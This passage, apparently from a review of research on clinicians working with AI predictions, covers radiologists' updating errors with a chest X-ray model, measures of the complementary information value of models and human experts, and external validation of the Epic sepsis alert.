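|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| With automation neglect only | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 51% |
| With signal dependence neglect only | 2.67 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| With both errors | 2.67 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 65% |

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in the second and fourth rows from their data, first assuming that radiologists use the correct ratio and then that they use the ratio for all patients. The last row fits the radiologists' behaviour best. With b at 0.26, a prediction that should double the odds of a finding raises them by only about 20%. In the example, this caution limits the error, since a radiologist who gave full weight to the wrong ratio would end up at 80%.

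The second row shows why automation neglect alone could not have made the readings worse. The radiologist moves from 60% towards the correct 43% but stops at 51%. If d is exactly 1 and b is between 0 and 1, the new probability always lies between the old one and the correct one, so the radiologist crosses a threshold only when a Bayesian would cross it too. Some calls that should change stay the same, but this leaves the radiologist no worse off than before. A d slightly different from 1, as in the table, could make a few calls worse. But with signal dependence neglect, the radiologist can move in the wrong direction, from 60% up to 65% when the correct probability is below 50%.

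### Evidence that radiologists count the image twice

Fitting the equation requires knowing the correct answer for each combination of the radiologist's judgment and the AI model's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate this answer for X-rays, whereas a researcher can calculate it in a laboratory experiment with coloured balls. They trained a machine-learning program to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI model's predictions, and always tested it on patients who were not in its training data. They used only Designs 2 and 3, in which the same radiologist read the same case with and without the AI model.

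The researchers also had to account for noise, since a radiologist may assign the same X-ray a probability of 50% one day and 65% another. To do this, they used other radiologists' readings of the same case, which reflect what is in the image but not the first radiologist's errors.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared three versions of the equation. In the first, radiologists use the ratio for all patients. In the other two, they use the correct ratio, based either on the finding in question or on all the findings at once. A statistic that measures misfit was 3.25 for the first version, 32.22 for the second and 29.27 for the third, and formal tests rejected the second and third in favour of the first. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, but they repeated it with a different statistical method and with a wider set of findings, and the first version fitted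 best each time.

The raw answers also support this. When the AI model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, while the estimated Bayesian would have given lower ones. Automation neglect alone can't explain this, because it makes radiologists adjust their probabilities too little, not in the opposite direction.

For a more detailed test, Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings into three groups by comparing the two likelihood ratios. The table lists changes in the deviation from the reference standard, so a negative number is an improvement.

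| Effect of using the ratio for all patients | Share of readings | Observed change | Bayesian | Both errors | Automation neglect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

Only the equation with both errors correctly predicts that readings in the last group get worse. It predicts the size of the changes less accurately, and radiologists in the first group improved about five times as much as it implies. The average observed change, weighted by each group's share of readings, is +0.002, because the large gain in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest.

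When the AI model was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their own probabilities on average, and this is where they improved most clearly. This doesn't fit a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists fear being sued over a missed finding and so take whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI model's, because a radiologist who did this would never lower a probability.

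The equation describes how the radiologists' answers changed but doesn't show how they reasoned. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI model works. Open distrust is probably not the main reason for the low b, since only 16% said in the survey afterwards that they thought the model was inaccurate.

### Which radiologists gain

With the AI model, 48% of the radiologists improved on the two main findings. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the predictions only to them.

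Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such a rule among 140 of the participants, using 15 findings. They measured error as the distance in percentage points between a radiologist's probability and the panel's average. The AI model's effect ranged from increasing one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not reliably predict who would benefit, separately or together.

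Radiologists' skill also did not reliably predict how much they gained from the AI model. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, and the relation between the two across all the findings was not statistically significant. They used separate cases because a radiologist who happens to read badly in the unaided session, perhaps from tiredness, looks less skilled than usual, and the return to normal in the next session looks like a benefit of the AI model. When they used the same cases for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error appeared to go with about a third of a point of improvement. That relation was highly significant, but it came mostly from this kind of chance variation between sessions.

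These results don't contradict the large gains Ho and colleagues found among junior radiographers, because Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists. Beginners may well gain more than specialists even if experience makes little difference to how much radiologists gain.

The accuracy of the prediction mattered more than which radiologist was reading the X-ray. When the AI model was within 20 points of the panel's probability, seeing its prediction reduced the radiologist's error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, the radiologist's error rose by almost 17 points. Errors that large occurred in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group. Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues caution that they could not separate the effect of a wrong prediction from the effect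 of the case itself, because the X-rays the AI model gets wrong may be unusual in other ways.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 85% of the time has a gap of ten percentage points. Martin treats a smaller gap as better calibration. This measure gives a single figure for each person and is cruder than checking calibration at every level of probability.

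Martin found that, among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI model. A radiologist one standard deviation below the mean in accuracy gained 0.69 percentage points more than an average one. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. Accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two effects partly offset each other. When the analysis included accuracy but not calibration, the effect of accuracy was half as large and just short of significance (p = 0.052).

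The evidence for the calibration effect is fairly weak, although it makes sense that someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong will also know when to rely on the AI model. The effect was no longer significant when Martin used only Design 1 (p = 0.17) or only the readings with a patient history (p = 0.24), which are the closest to ordinary practice. The estimates were still positive, and smaller samples make any effect harder to detect.

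The results also don't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make them better at using the AI model. An experiment outside radiology, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), gives some reason to think it might. Participants who had help calibrating their self-confidence were more accurate than the AI model alone, while the others were not.

### A small gain in accuracy and no gain in probabilities

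Martin also found that the radiologists were slightly more accurate with the AI model. Across 15 findings, their share of correct calls rose from 90.09% to 90.61%. With 15 calls per X-ray, that is about one more correct call for every 13 X-rays.

This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues, who found no average gain using the same radiologists and the same panel. The number of findings probably doesn't explain the difference, because they repeated their analysis on 13 of the 15 findings and again found no improvement. For a fourteenth, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the estimate suggested slightly worse readings.

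The scoring is a likelier reason. Martin counted a reading as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's average. Suppose two patients have no opacity. After seeing the predictions, a radiologist changes the estimated probability of an opacity from 5% to 20% for the first patient and from 55% to 45% for the second. The total deviation rises by 5 percentage points, but the number of correct calls goes from one to two. Uncertain predictions that raise low probabilities a little therefore count against the AI model in the analysis of deviation but not in the analysis of correct calls.

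Some of the gain may also come from Design 3, in which radiologists always read with the AI model on their second look at a case. Together, the two analyses rule out a large average benefit from this AI model, but a small benefit is still possible.

### Objections and checks

The most obvious objection is that the AI model is old. CheXpert dates from 2019, and further analysis of the data can't show what radiologists would do with a better model. A more accurate model would presumably give fewer predictions in the uncertain range, where the harm occurred. In the study by Seah and colleagues, radiologists gained a lot from a model far more accurate than they were, but they remained well below its accuracy, as one would expect if they also gave it too little weight. However, nobody has fitted the updating equation to their readings, and the weights could differ for a model that radiologists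 have more reason to trust.

A second objection is that the panel may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards, including a lower cut-off of 30%, the panel's average probability without any cut-off, and only the cases on which the panel was clearly above or below 50%. Confident predictions still generally helped, and uncertain ones still generally did harm.

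Other results varied more with the choice of standard. When the standard was the average of the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai panel, the AI model did better than only 43% to 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The model was about average by that standard, so it is less surprising that its predictions didn't help. When the standard was the panel's average probability, the predictions reduced the deviation by 0.006, which was borderline statistically significant.

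The measured benefit of the history also depends on the standard. The panel had read the history, so participants who read it too could come closer to the panel's view by picking up the same cues, whether or not those cues were right. The history brought no improvement when the standard was based on participants who had seen only the X-ray. In the clear cases, the reduction was 0.004, with a standard error of the same size. The 4.0% figure is therefore less certain than it looks, though earlier studies of referral notes still make it plausible that the history helps.

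Radiologists normally write reports and rarely state a probability, so they may have used the slider inconsistently, with one person's 70% meaning the same as another's 50%. To check whether this affected the results, Agarwal and colleagues converted each radiologist's answers into the frequency with which the finding was actually present. They also grouped the answers into the slider's six labelled ranges, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". The pattern of gains and losses remained after both changes.

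The estimated weights were less robust. When Agarwal and colleagues used the converted probabilities for the radiologists' own judgment, the weight on the AI prediction (b) rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own judgment (d) fell from 0.88 to 0.64, making them almost equal. Signal dependence neglect still fitted much better than the alternatives, though none fitted well. The evidence that radiologists double-count the image is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give the AI model too little weight relative to themselves. Some of the apparent automation neglect may come from a mismatch between the numbers on the slider and what radiologists meant by them.

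The fourth objection is that the radiologists had little time to get used to the AI model. Most read 60 cases, half of them with its predictions. Those in Design 2 read 240 over at least six weeks, and the effect of the predictions did not change noticeably from one session to the next. However, the radiologists never learned which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that a prediction of 40% is reassuring for a suspicious X-ray. Feedback on real cases or direct training by a hospital might teach them this, but the experiment tested neither.

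Motivation seems to have mattered less. In Designs 1 and 3, randomly chosen radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accurate answers. They did no better than the others, with or without the AI model.

The readings are now in a public dataset called Collab-CXR, which also includes the time spent on each case, the answers of the five panel members and the survey. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses the Design 1 readings made without a patient history to study when to consult a radiologist, the AI model or both. Agarwal and colleagues had studied a similar question with the data and concluded that radiologists should rarely read with the AI model's help.

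All of this work, including that of Yu and colleagues and Martin, uses the same 324 patients, the same AI model and many of the same radiologists, so agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than agreement among separate experiments would be. Independent data are hard to find. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) used two larger collections of chest X-rays to check its results from Collab-CXR, but neither contained readings made with an AI model's help, so those readings had to be simulated.

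## Measuring what the AI model and the radiologist each add

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did not improve on average when they saw an AI model's predictions, although the best combination of radiologist and model would have outperformed most radiologists. A hospital that saw only that its radiologists had not improved could not tell whether the model had nothing to add or the radiologists had misused it. It could find out by calculating how well an ideal user would decide with and without the model's output. The calculation requires only past cases, so the hospital can do it before any clinician sees a prediction.

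### The gain for an ideal user

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, set out the calculation for any decision under uncertainty. The state is the fact that matters, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The decision is the clinician's choice of a treatment or a stated probability. The payoff is a score for each combination of decision and state. The signals are the available pieces of information, including the radiologist's reading and the AI model's prediction.

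The ideal user is a Bayesian who knows how often each combination of signals occurs in patients with and without the disease. Given a set of signals V, this user works out the probability of disease and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is their average payoff. With no signals, they make the same decision for every patient, choosing the one with the highest average payoff. The information value of V is R(V) minus the average payoff with no signals.

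If D is the radiologist's reading and V is the AI model's prediction, the complementary information value of the model is

R(D and V) − R(D).

The value the model adds to the radiologist is zero if the prediction gives no information about the disease, or if the radiologist's reading already contains all the useful information in the prediction. Swapping D and V gives the value the radiologist adds to the model.

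Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and the score is 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability. With no information, the ideal user states 50% for everyone and scores 0.75. A radiologist makes the right call for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without it. An ideal user who knows this states 80% after a positive call and 20% after a negative one. The squared error is 0.04 when the call is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, which averages 0.16, so the average score is 0.84.

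Now add an AI model that is also right 80% of the time but always agrees with the radiologist. The ideal user learns nothing new and still scores 0.84. A different model is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the radiologist's. Among 1,000 patients, the two would give these results:

| Radiologist | AI model | Patients | With pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
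| Positive | Positive | 310 | 280 | 90% |
| Positive | Negative | 190 | 120 | 63% |
| Negative | Positive | 190 | 70 | 37% |
| Negative | Negative | 310 | 30 | 10% |

An ideal user who states the probabilities in the last column scores 0.857, so this model adds about 0.017. It is less accurate than the first model but more useful to this radiologist.

### Estimating the gain from past cases

In practice, nobody knows the exact frequencies in such a table, and a model's probabilities take too many values to tabulate. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the gain in four steps:

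1. Collect past cases with the radiologist's reading, the AI model's prediction and the outcome.
2. Train one program to predict the outcome from the reading and the prediction together, and another to predict it from the reading alone.
3. For each case, take the probability from each program and choose the decision with the highest expected payoff.
4. Score both decisions against the actual outcome, and average the difference over all cases.

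The researchers should train the programs on some cases and score them on others. Otherwise the program with more inputs can seem better only because it fit chance patterns. The programs also need to be well calibrated, because step 3 treats their probabilities as correct. Guo and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, poor calibration can make the estimate too low by at most twice the program's average calibration error.

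That margin can be large. Guo and colleagues estimated the total information value on chest X-ray data with three kinds of program. They got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Gradient boosting had the lowest calibration error, 0.026, but even an error that size allows a shortfall of 0.052, about half the estimate. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two AI models could therefore come from the choice of program.

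### X-rays, reports and blood tests

The chest X-ray data came from MIMIC-CXR, a public database of images and reports from a teaching hospital in Boston. The state was whether the patient had cardiac dysfunction. Guo and colleagues based this on blood tests for NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, and troponin, which leaks from damaged heart muscle, with cut-offs that depended on age. The blood tests provided a reference standard that did not depend on radiologists' opinions.

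Guo and colleagues trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays to predict this outcome, validated them on another 6,115 and tested them on a further 12,229. At least four of the five had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.78. The human readings came from reports that radiologists had written in ordinary practice without AI. A rule-based program classified each report as positive, negative or uncertain. The payoff was again 1 minus the squared error.

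Guo and colleagues measured the total gain an ideal user could get from the report label and all five models together. Each model added at least 20% of this total to what the label alone provided. The label also added information to each model's prediction, so an ideal user would do better with both than with either alone.

The comparison gives the AI models an advantage, however. Guo and colleagues trained them to predict the blood test results, while the radiologists were describing an image for another doctor and were not asked to estimate the probability of cardiac dysfunction. The three-way label also discards much of what the radiologists wrote. If one report describes a normal heart and another describes a heart at the upper limit of normal size, the program may label both negative, although the second patient is probably at higher risk. The radiologists may therefore already have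 had some of the information that the models appear to add.

The radiologists' contribution is also hard to interpret. They may have noticed something in the image that the models missed, which would be a reason to improve the image model. Or they may have read in the referring doctor's note that the patient was breathless, which would be a reason to give the model the patient's record.

### A ceiling on the gain

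Complementary information value is the most someone could gain by adding the prediction to the recorded reading. Clinicians may gain much less, as in the experiment with 227 radiologists, who seem to have counted the same evidence twice. In the MIMIC-CXR analysis, a radiologist could in principle also gain more than this maximum, because they know more about the patient than a three-way label records.

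Guo and colleagues compared how much an AI model's advice improved people's answers with how much it could have improved them. They used an existing dataset of 1,088 people who answered yes-or-no questions in four subjects before and after seeing the advice. The advice reduced people's squared error in every subject, but only by 12% to 37% of the maximum possible reduction, which is the advice's complementary information value.

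| Subject | Complementary information value | Actual reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census data | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The ceiling was only a rough guide to which advice would help most. The advice about cities had the lowest ceiling, but it reduced errors more than twice as much as the advice about census data.

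People also fell well short of the ceiling when they judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI model's predictions alone contained about 65% of the total information value. People's answers contained 15% before they saw the predictions and only about 30% afterward.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Squared error is a convenient payoff, but a hospital usually has to decide whether to treat or investigate a patient. In the pneumonia example, suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, so the threshold for treatment is 50%. The 70%-accurate model then adds nothing, because it never changes the decision. When it disagrees with the radiologist's positive reading, the probability of pneumonia falls from 80% to 63%, which is still above 50%. When it disagrees with a negative reading, the probability rises from 20% to 37%, which is still below 50%.

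If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 33% and the same model becomes useful. The ideal user now treats the 190 patients whom only the model called positive, which finds 70 more cases of pneumonia but adds 120 false alarms. This is a small net benefit because each miss counts double. The whole gain comes from the model's positive calls, since its negative calls never change the treatment. Guo and colleagues call the value of one particular prediction its instance-level value.

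Doctors disagree about where to set the threshold, so a hospital might want to know whether one AI model is better than another at every threshold. Guo and colleagues check this with a family of simple payoffs, one for each threshold between 0 and 1, each with only two possible decisions. Any payoff that rewards honest probabilities is a weighted mixture of these, so a model that adds at least as much as another at every threshold also adds at least as much under any such payoff. Statisticians call that model "Blackwell more informative" than the other, after the mathematician David Blackwell.

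Guo and colleagues compared the five models on the MIMIC-CXR data at thresholds 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer ranked first and Inception v3 last at every threshold, so the ranking doesn't depend on how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. But the differences were slight, and the ranking doesn't show whether any of the models would change enough decisions to be worth buying for a hospital.

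### Explaining the part the user is missing

Clinicians usually have to guess whether a prediction contains information they don't already have, whereas an ideal user would know. Guo and colleagues designed an explanation called ILIV-SHAP to help clinicians with this. It builds on SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages the results over all possible orders. SHAP gives a high score to an input that moves the prediction a long way, even if the user has already taken that input into account.

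ILIV-SHAP instead divides the prediction's instance-level value among the inputs. As each input is revealed, it records how much the updated prediction would improve the payoff of an ideal user who already has the human's judgment. The researchers estimate what people already know from a set of earlier human judgments, which the method requires. An input scores highly only if it contributes information that people's judgments tend to lack.

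Guo and colleagues tested the explanation on 421 people recruited online, who estimated the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person priced 12 houses from six features, then revised the prices after seeing an AI model's estimate. The researchers disguised two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values. People could get little information from these two features, but a model could still learn from them.

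About half the participants worked with a model that used all six features, and the others worked with one that used only the four ordinary features. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, but the first model still had more than twice the complementary information value. For one house, it predicted $134,900. The ordinary SHAP scores showed that the lack of a fireplace had lowered this estimate by $13,300 and Feature Y had lowered it by $6,200. But ILIV-SHAP ranked Feature Y first, presumably because people had already allowed for the missing fireplace.

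| Average reduction in pricing error, in percentage points | Model with all six features | Model with four features |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction with SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction with SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, adding ILIV-SHAP reduced the error by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for ordinary SHAP alone (p = 0.002). With the four-feature model, people who saw ILIV-SHAP improved least. An explanation that highlights new information may distract or mislead people when the model provides little of it, so a hospital would need to estimate the model's complementary information value before using such explanations.

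The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people gain more from a model with more complementary information. The six-feature model reduced errors slightly more than the four-feature model, averaged over the three kinds of explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). People who saw only the prediction did slightly better with the four-feature model.

The significance tests treat each person's 12 house prices as separate observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The task was also designed to contain information that people could not use, and no clinicians took part. An X-ray has no short list of named features, so radiologists would need a different display, and whether it would help them is unknown.

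### Testing for knowledge beyond the algorithm's inputs

To calculate complementary information value, researchers have to choose a payoff and fit prediction models. A simpler test only checks whether clinicians' decisions contain information that the algorithm's inputs do not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

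Emergency physicians decide whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps them decide by adding up points for nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. It leaves out others, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within that time.

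By this standard, the score did better than the physicians overall. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 24%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, as guidelines suggest, would have given a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%. These figures alone don't show whether the physicians had anything to contribute.

The test instead uses pairs of patients with identical values for all nine characteristics. No algorithm that uses only those values can tell the two patients apart. If the physicians can't either, swapping the two admission decisions should be as likely to correct an error as to cause one. Alur and colleagues randomly swapped decisions within the pairs and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the altered decisions were at least as accurate as the real ones.

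In most of the 1,000 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made no difference because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Swapping would have caused an error in 42 pairs and corrected an error in 2 (p < 0.001). The physicians were therefore using information beyond the nine characteristics, even though the score was arguably more accurate.

The test used by Alur and colleagues assumes that the decision to admit a patient does not influence the outcome at all, but it can. An admitted patient may receive an urgent procedure that a similar patient sent home would have managed without, and the admission then looks like good judgment. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited because a different specialist decides on the procedure and because they could see readmissions.

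The test also doesn't show how much the physicians' knowledge adds to the prediction. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) measured this in the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They divided the patients into seven groups so that small decision trees, using the nine characteristics and the score, could not usefully separate the patients within a group. They then predicted the outcome once from the group alone and once from the group and the physician's decision.

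In 724 patients set aside for testing, the average squared error was 0.144 without the physician's decision and 0.136 with it. The difference of 0.008, called the complementary information value, was not statistically significant. Physicians had admitted nearly everyone, so their yes-or-no decisions contained little information about what they knew. Asking each physician for a probability might have shown a larger gain.

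### Radiologists and eight image models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used the same approach on chest X-rays. They compared eight leading models from a public competition with the three radiologists tested in the CheXpert study, using the same 500 X-rays and five-radiologist reference standard. On atelectasis, the three radiologists did about as well as the models overall.

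All eight models called the same 148 X-rays (29.6%) positive for atelectasis. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group without atelectasis. They had only the image and not the patient's history, so they must have seen something the models missed, or labelled X-rays in similar ways to the five colleagues who set the reference standard. The analysis relied on the models' yes-or-no calls, and their probabilities might also have separated some of these patients from those with atelectasis.

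But the radiologists also cleared some patients who did have atelectasis. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had it and 42 did not, which gives the following counts.

| | Correctly cleared | Wrongly cleared | Atelectasis among all those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | 49% |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | 59% |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | 47% |

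The first radiologist's reading is informative, since patients they called positive had a 79% chance of atelectasis, compared with 49% for patients they cleared. But if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm, the threshold for a positive call is below 47%, and a hospital should keep calling all 148 patients positive whatever any of the three radiologists says.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this point in general by proving that the value of consulting a radiologist equals the average loss from keeping the AI model's decision after learning the radiologist's answer. This value is zero unless some possible answer would change the decision. The paper's criticism applies to tests that only look for extra information. Guo and colleagues' formula already accounts for it, provided that the payoff reflects the actual choice between treating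 and not treating.

Shah and colleagues also tested this with the CheXpert X-rays. They paired each of five radiologists with each of five findings and used the other radiologists' majority vote as the standard. For each pair, they estimated how much the radiologist's answer improved the AI model's probabilities and how much it improved decisions. The two improvements were moderately correlated (0.48) at a decision threshold of 50%, but the correlation was close to zero at 17%. At 83%, the radiologist's answer never changed the decision in 18 of the 25 pairs, although it still made the probabilities more accurate.

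The AI model in this test was weak. With a threshold of 50%, sending a random half of the X-rays to a radiologist increased the share of correct decisions by 20 percentage points, so the model must have been wrong on about 40% or more of the X-rays. Radiologists would add less to a better model. The mathematical result holds for any model, though, and a hospital that has chosen its threshold can apply it directly.

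### Why a better AI model can add less

When a hospital replaces its AI model with a more accurate one, it might expect its radiologists to gain more. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain why this may not happen. The value of the AI model to a particular person, which they call its marginal value, is what an ideal user could gain by adding the prediction to what that person knows. It is the same quantity as the complementary information value of Guo and colleagues. The actual gain is then

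actual gain = marginal value − loss from using the prediction badly.

If the loss is larger than the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI model than without it.

Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of equally reliable clues about a patient to show what determines the marginal value. The radiologist averages one set of clues and the AI model averages another, and the overlap is the share of the model's clues that the radiologist also has. A model can become more accurate by using more of the clues that the radiologist already has, but this doesn't help the radiologist much.

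Suppose the radiologist has 40 clues, and what is known before anyone looks at the patient is worth another 10. The hospital replaces a model that has 20 clues with one that has 40. The formulas of Amin and colleagues give these results, with each reduction measured against the radiologist's squared error when working alone:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in the model | 20 | 40 |
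| Clues the radiologist already has | 5 | 35 |
| Overlap | 25% | 87.5% |
| Reduction in error for an ideal user | 19% | 5% |
| Reduction for a user who treats the two as independent | 18% | 1% |

The new model is as accurate as the radiologist, and the old one was clearly less accurate. But the new model adds much less to the radiologist's reading, because it has only 5 clues that the radiologist lacks, while the old one had 15. The last row shows the results for a radiologist who counts the shared clues twice. This mistake does little harm when the overlap is small, but it removes most of the benefit when the overlap is large.

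Amin and colleagues prove that if the overlap between the model and the radiologist stays the same, a more accurate model always adds more for an ideal user. They expect the overlap to stay roughly constant when each new model draws more clues at random from the same sources. The overlap could rise if developers train a model to reproduce radiologists' reports, since the model would learn mostly what radiologists already notice. Training the model on later diagnoses or giving it data that radiologists don't see could reduce the overlap.

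Two sources of information can also be worth more together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one source is available, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both are positive, the chance is 83%, which could be high enough to justify it.

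This is all theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real clinical work to future research. They also assume that the radiologist's knowledge stays the same after the AI model is introduced. A radiologist who looked less carefully because of the AI model would have fewer clues of their own, and the calculation would no longer describe what the two can achieve together.

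## Sepsis alerts: a prediction model that may repeat what clinicians already know

A patient's record lists the tests and drugs that clinicians have ordered, so an AI model that uses the record can base its predictions partly on their judgment. For example, a doctor who orders a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, usually suspects an infection already. A model that relies on such orders may add little to what the doctor knows. Hospitals use sepsis alerts to start antibiotics and fluids earlier, and an alert can't help with that if it arrives after treatment has begun.

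### From the record to an alert

Much of the research concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released the first version in 2018. That version is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and its inputs include antibiotics. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Its inputs are age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

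Both versions give every patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. The score rises with the risk of sepsis but is not a probability. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert in the record prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Many hospitals let staff mute further alerts for some hours after a false one.

Other systems notify several people at once. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for a trial in Saudi Arabia, describes an alert that goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a physician must both acknowledge it.

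### The 2021 validation

Hundreds of US hospitals had the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), which combined three outside studies and found a pooled AUC of 0.65.

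At a threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It identified 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

All but 183 of the 843 patients were already getting antibiotics on time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. Even 183 may overstate how many diagnoses doctors had missed, since a doctor can suspect sepsis and still be slow to treat it.

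Epic's better figures may come partly from its reference standard. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes that Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment and care patients received, while the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria. If patients are counted as having sepsis because doctors treated them for it, a model with antibiotics among its inputs is using part of the outcome it is meant to predict.

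### Detecting the doctor's suspicion

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that gives a high score to everyone with a culture order, and a low score to everyone else, has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.85. But doctors learn nothing new from the score, because it only reflects their own orders. If we count only the scores from before the orders, every patient has the same low score and the AUC is 0.5.

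Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made this comparison for the first version of the Epic model, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which often rises in the blood in severe sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and repeated the analysis with progressively earlier cut-off times.

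| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores calculated after patients developed sepsis. Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

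Reliance on orders probably explains only part of the drop, because the record also contains less of other kinds of information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before the orders. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

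Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the sepsis patients' scores relative to the others'. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours, while half of the others stayed for at least 86 hours, which gave them many more chances of a high score. The results are therefore good evidence that the model gave no useful warning before doctors acted, but weaker evidence about why it didn't.

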